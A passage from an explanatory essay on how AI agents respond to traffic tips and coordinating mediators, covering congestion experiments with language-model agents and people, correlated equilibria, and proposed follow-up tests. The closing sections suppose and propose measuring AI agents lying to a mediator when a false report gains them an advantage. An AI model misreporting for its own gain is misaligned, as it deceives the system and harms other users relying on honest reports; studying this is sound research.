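| The same tip, plus a warning that others may switch to that road | 4% | 95 minutes |

The warning made about 96% of the agents stay on one road. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, an agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents rarely did, and when Ezaki and colleagues extended the runs to 100 days, none of the groups got out of this pattern. In a sample of the reasons agents gave, 89% mentioned other drivers switching roads or crowding one.

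Other models reacted in the same direction but less strongly. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the plain tip 26% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 24%, and the warning lowered both figures to 13%. GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, followed the tip only 5% of the time at its default reasoning setting, even without the warning, and its trips averaged 92 minutes. Better reasoning doesn't necessarily help if every agent reaches the same conclusion about the others.

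The plain tip worked well only because about half of the 50 agents ignored it, so these figures should not be read as rates of obedience to good advice. If all the agents had followed the tip, they would all have been on the same road. When Ezaki and colleagues added yesterday's travel times to the tip, 82% followed it and the average trip rose from 64 to 80 minutes.

A weak mediator would privately advise 25 agents to take each road. If only one agent ignored its advice, its trip would take 61.6 minutes instead of 60, so it would have a reason to comply whatever it thought of tips in general. Shared second-guessing would also do less damage, because if every agent did the opposite of what the mediator suggested, there would still be 25 on each road.

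This protection depends on the roads being identical. In the example with two services, the mediator advises 400 flexible agents to use A and 200 to use B. If they all did the opposite of what it advised, B would have 500 agents and be much slower than A. Agents might also follow one suggestion more readily than the other, for example because they all think A is the better service.

Giving different agents different messages may help. In one part of the experiment, Ezaki and colleagues gave 5 of 20 agents the tip with the warning and the other 15 yesterday's travel times, and the average trip took 65 minutes. It took 71 minutes when everyone got the travel times and 95 when everyone got the warning. But the messages didn't depend on anything the agents had reported, and none told an agent what to do.

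### How people respond

People did much better than the AI agents with the same messages. Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 people to play in groups of 20. Their trips averaged about 62 minutes, whether they received the travel times or the tip and warning. Some people nearly always took the recommended road and others nearly always avoided it, so their habits roughly cancelled out. The AI agents differed far less from one another. With the warning, 98 of 100 agents took the recommended road less than 10% of the time.

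Another 240 people played in mixed groups, all of which got the tip and the warning. They gradually learned to use the road that the AI agents avoided:

| AI agents in a group of 20 | Average trip, people | Average trip, AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 | 57 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 15 | 44 minutes | 80 minutes |

In a real market, the agents' owners would bear that cost, so they would have good reason to want a mediator or a different model.

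Laboratory experiments with private recommendations are closer to what a weak mediator does. Timothy Cason and Tridib Sharma (2007) studied a two-player game in which each player would like to be aggressive while the other gives way. Although the recommendations formed a correlated equilibrium, people were reluctant to follow some of them when playing against other people. They followed those recommendations when playing against robots that always obeyed. In a similar game, John Duffy and Nick Feltovich (2010) found that people followed recommendations only if these formed a correlated equilibrium and gave higher payoffs than the Nash equilibria.

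The theorem assumes that the other agents behave well. Cason and Sharma's result suggests that an agent also has to expect them to. The reasons Ezaki and colleagues collected suggest that AI agents, too, consider whether the others will behave well. A mediator might therefore have to tell agents that the others have received different suggestions and usually follow them. It isn't known whether AI agents would believe this.

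### A test that would settle more

The game with two data formats would be a good direct test of whether incentives affect how often AI agents lie. Researchers could tell agents which format they dislike, let them report anything, and send everyone to one format. Half the groups would get the mediator that decides by whether a count is odd or even, and half would get the noisy vote. If agents knew the other reports, any agent on the losing side could gain 0.2 by lying to the first mediator, but lying to the second could only hurt the liar. If AI agents respond to incentives as the matching experiments suggest, they should lie often to the first mediator and rarely to the second.

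A second experiment could use the two services, where agents could both lie and disobey. Researchers could vary whether the agents share a model, whether their owners ask for the lowest possible delay, and what the agents hear about each other's behaviour. Fifty agents would be too few for the theorem to give a useful guarantee, but enough to see whether the agents report honestly and follow advice that is good for them.
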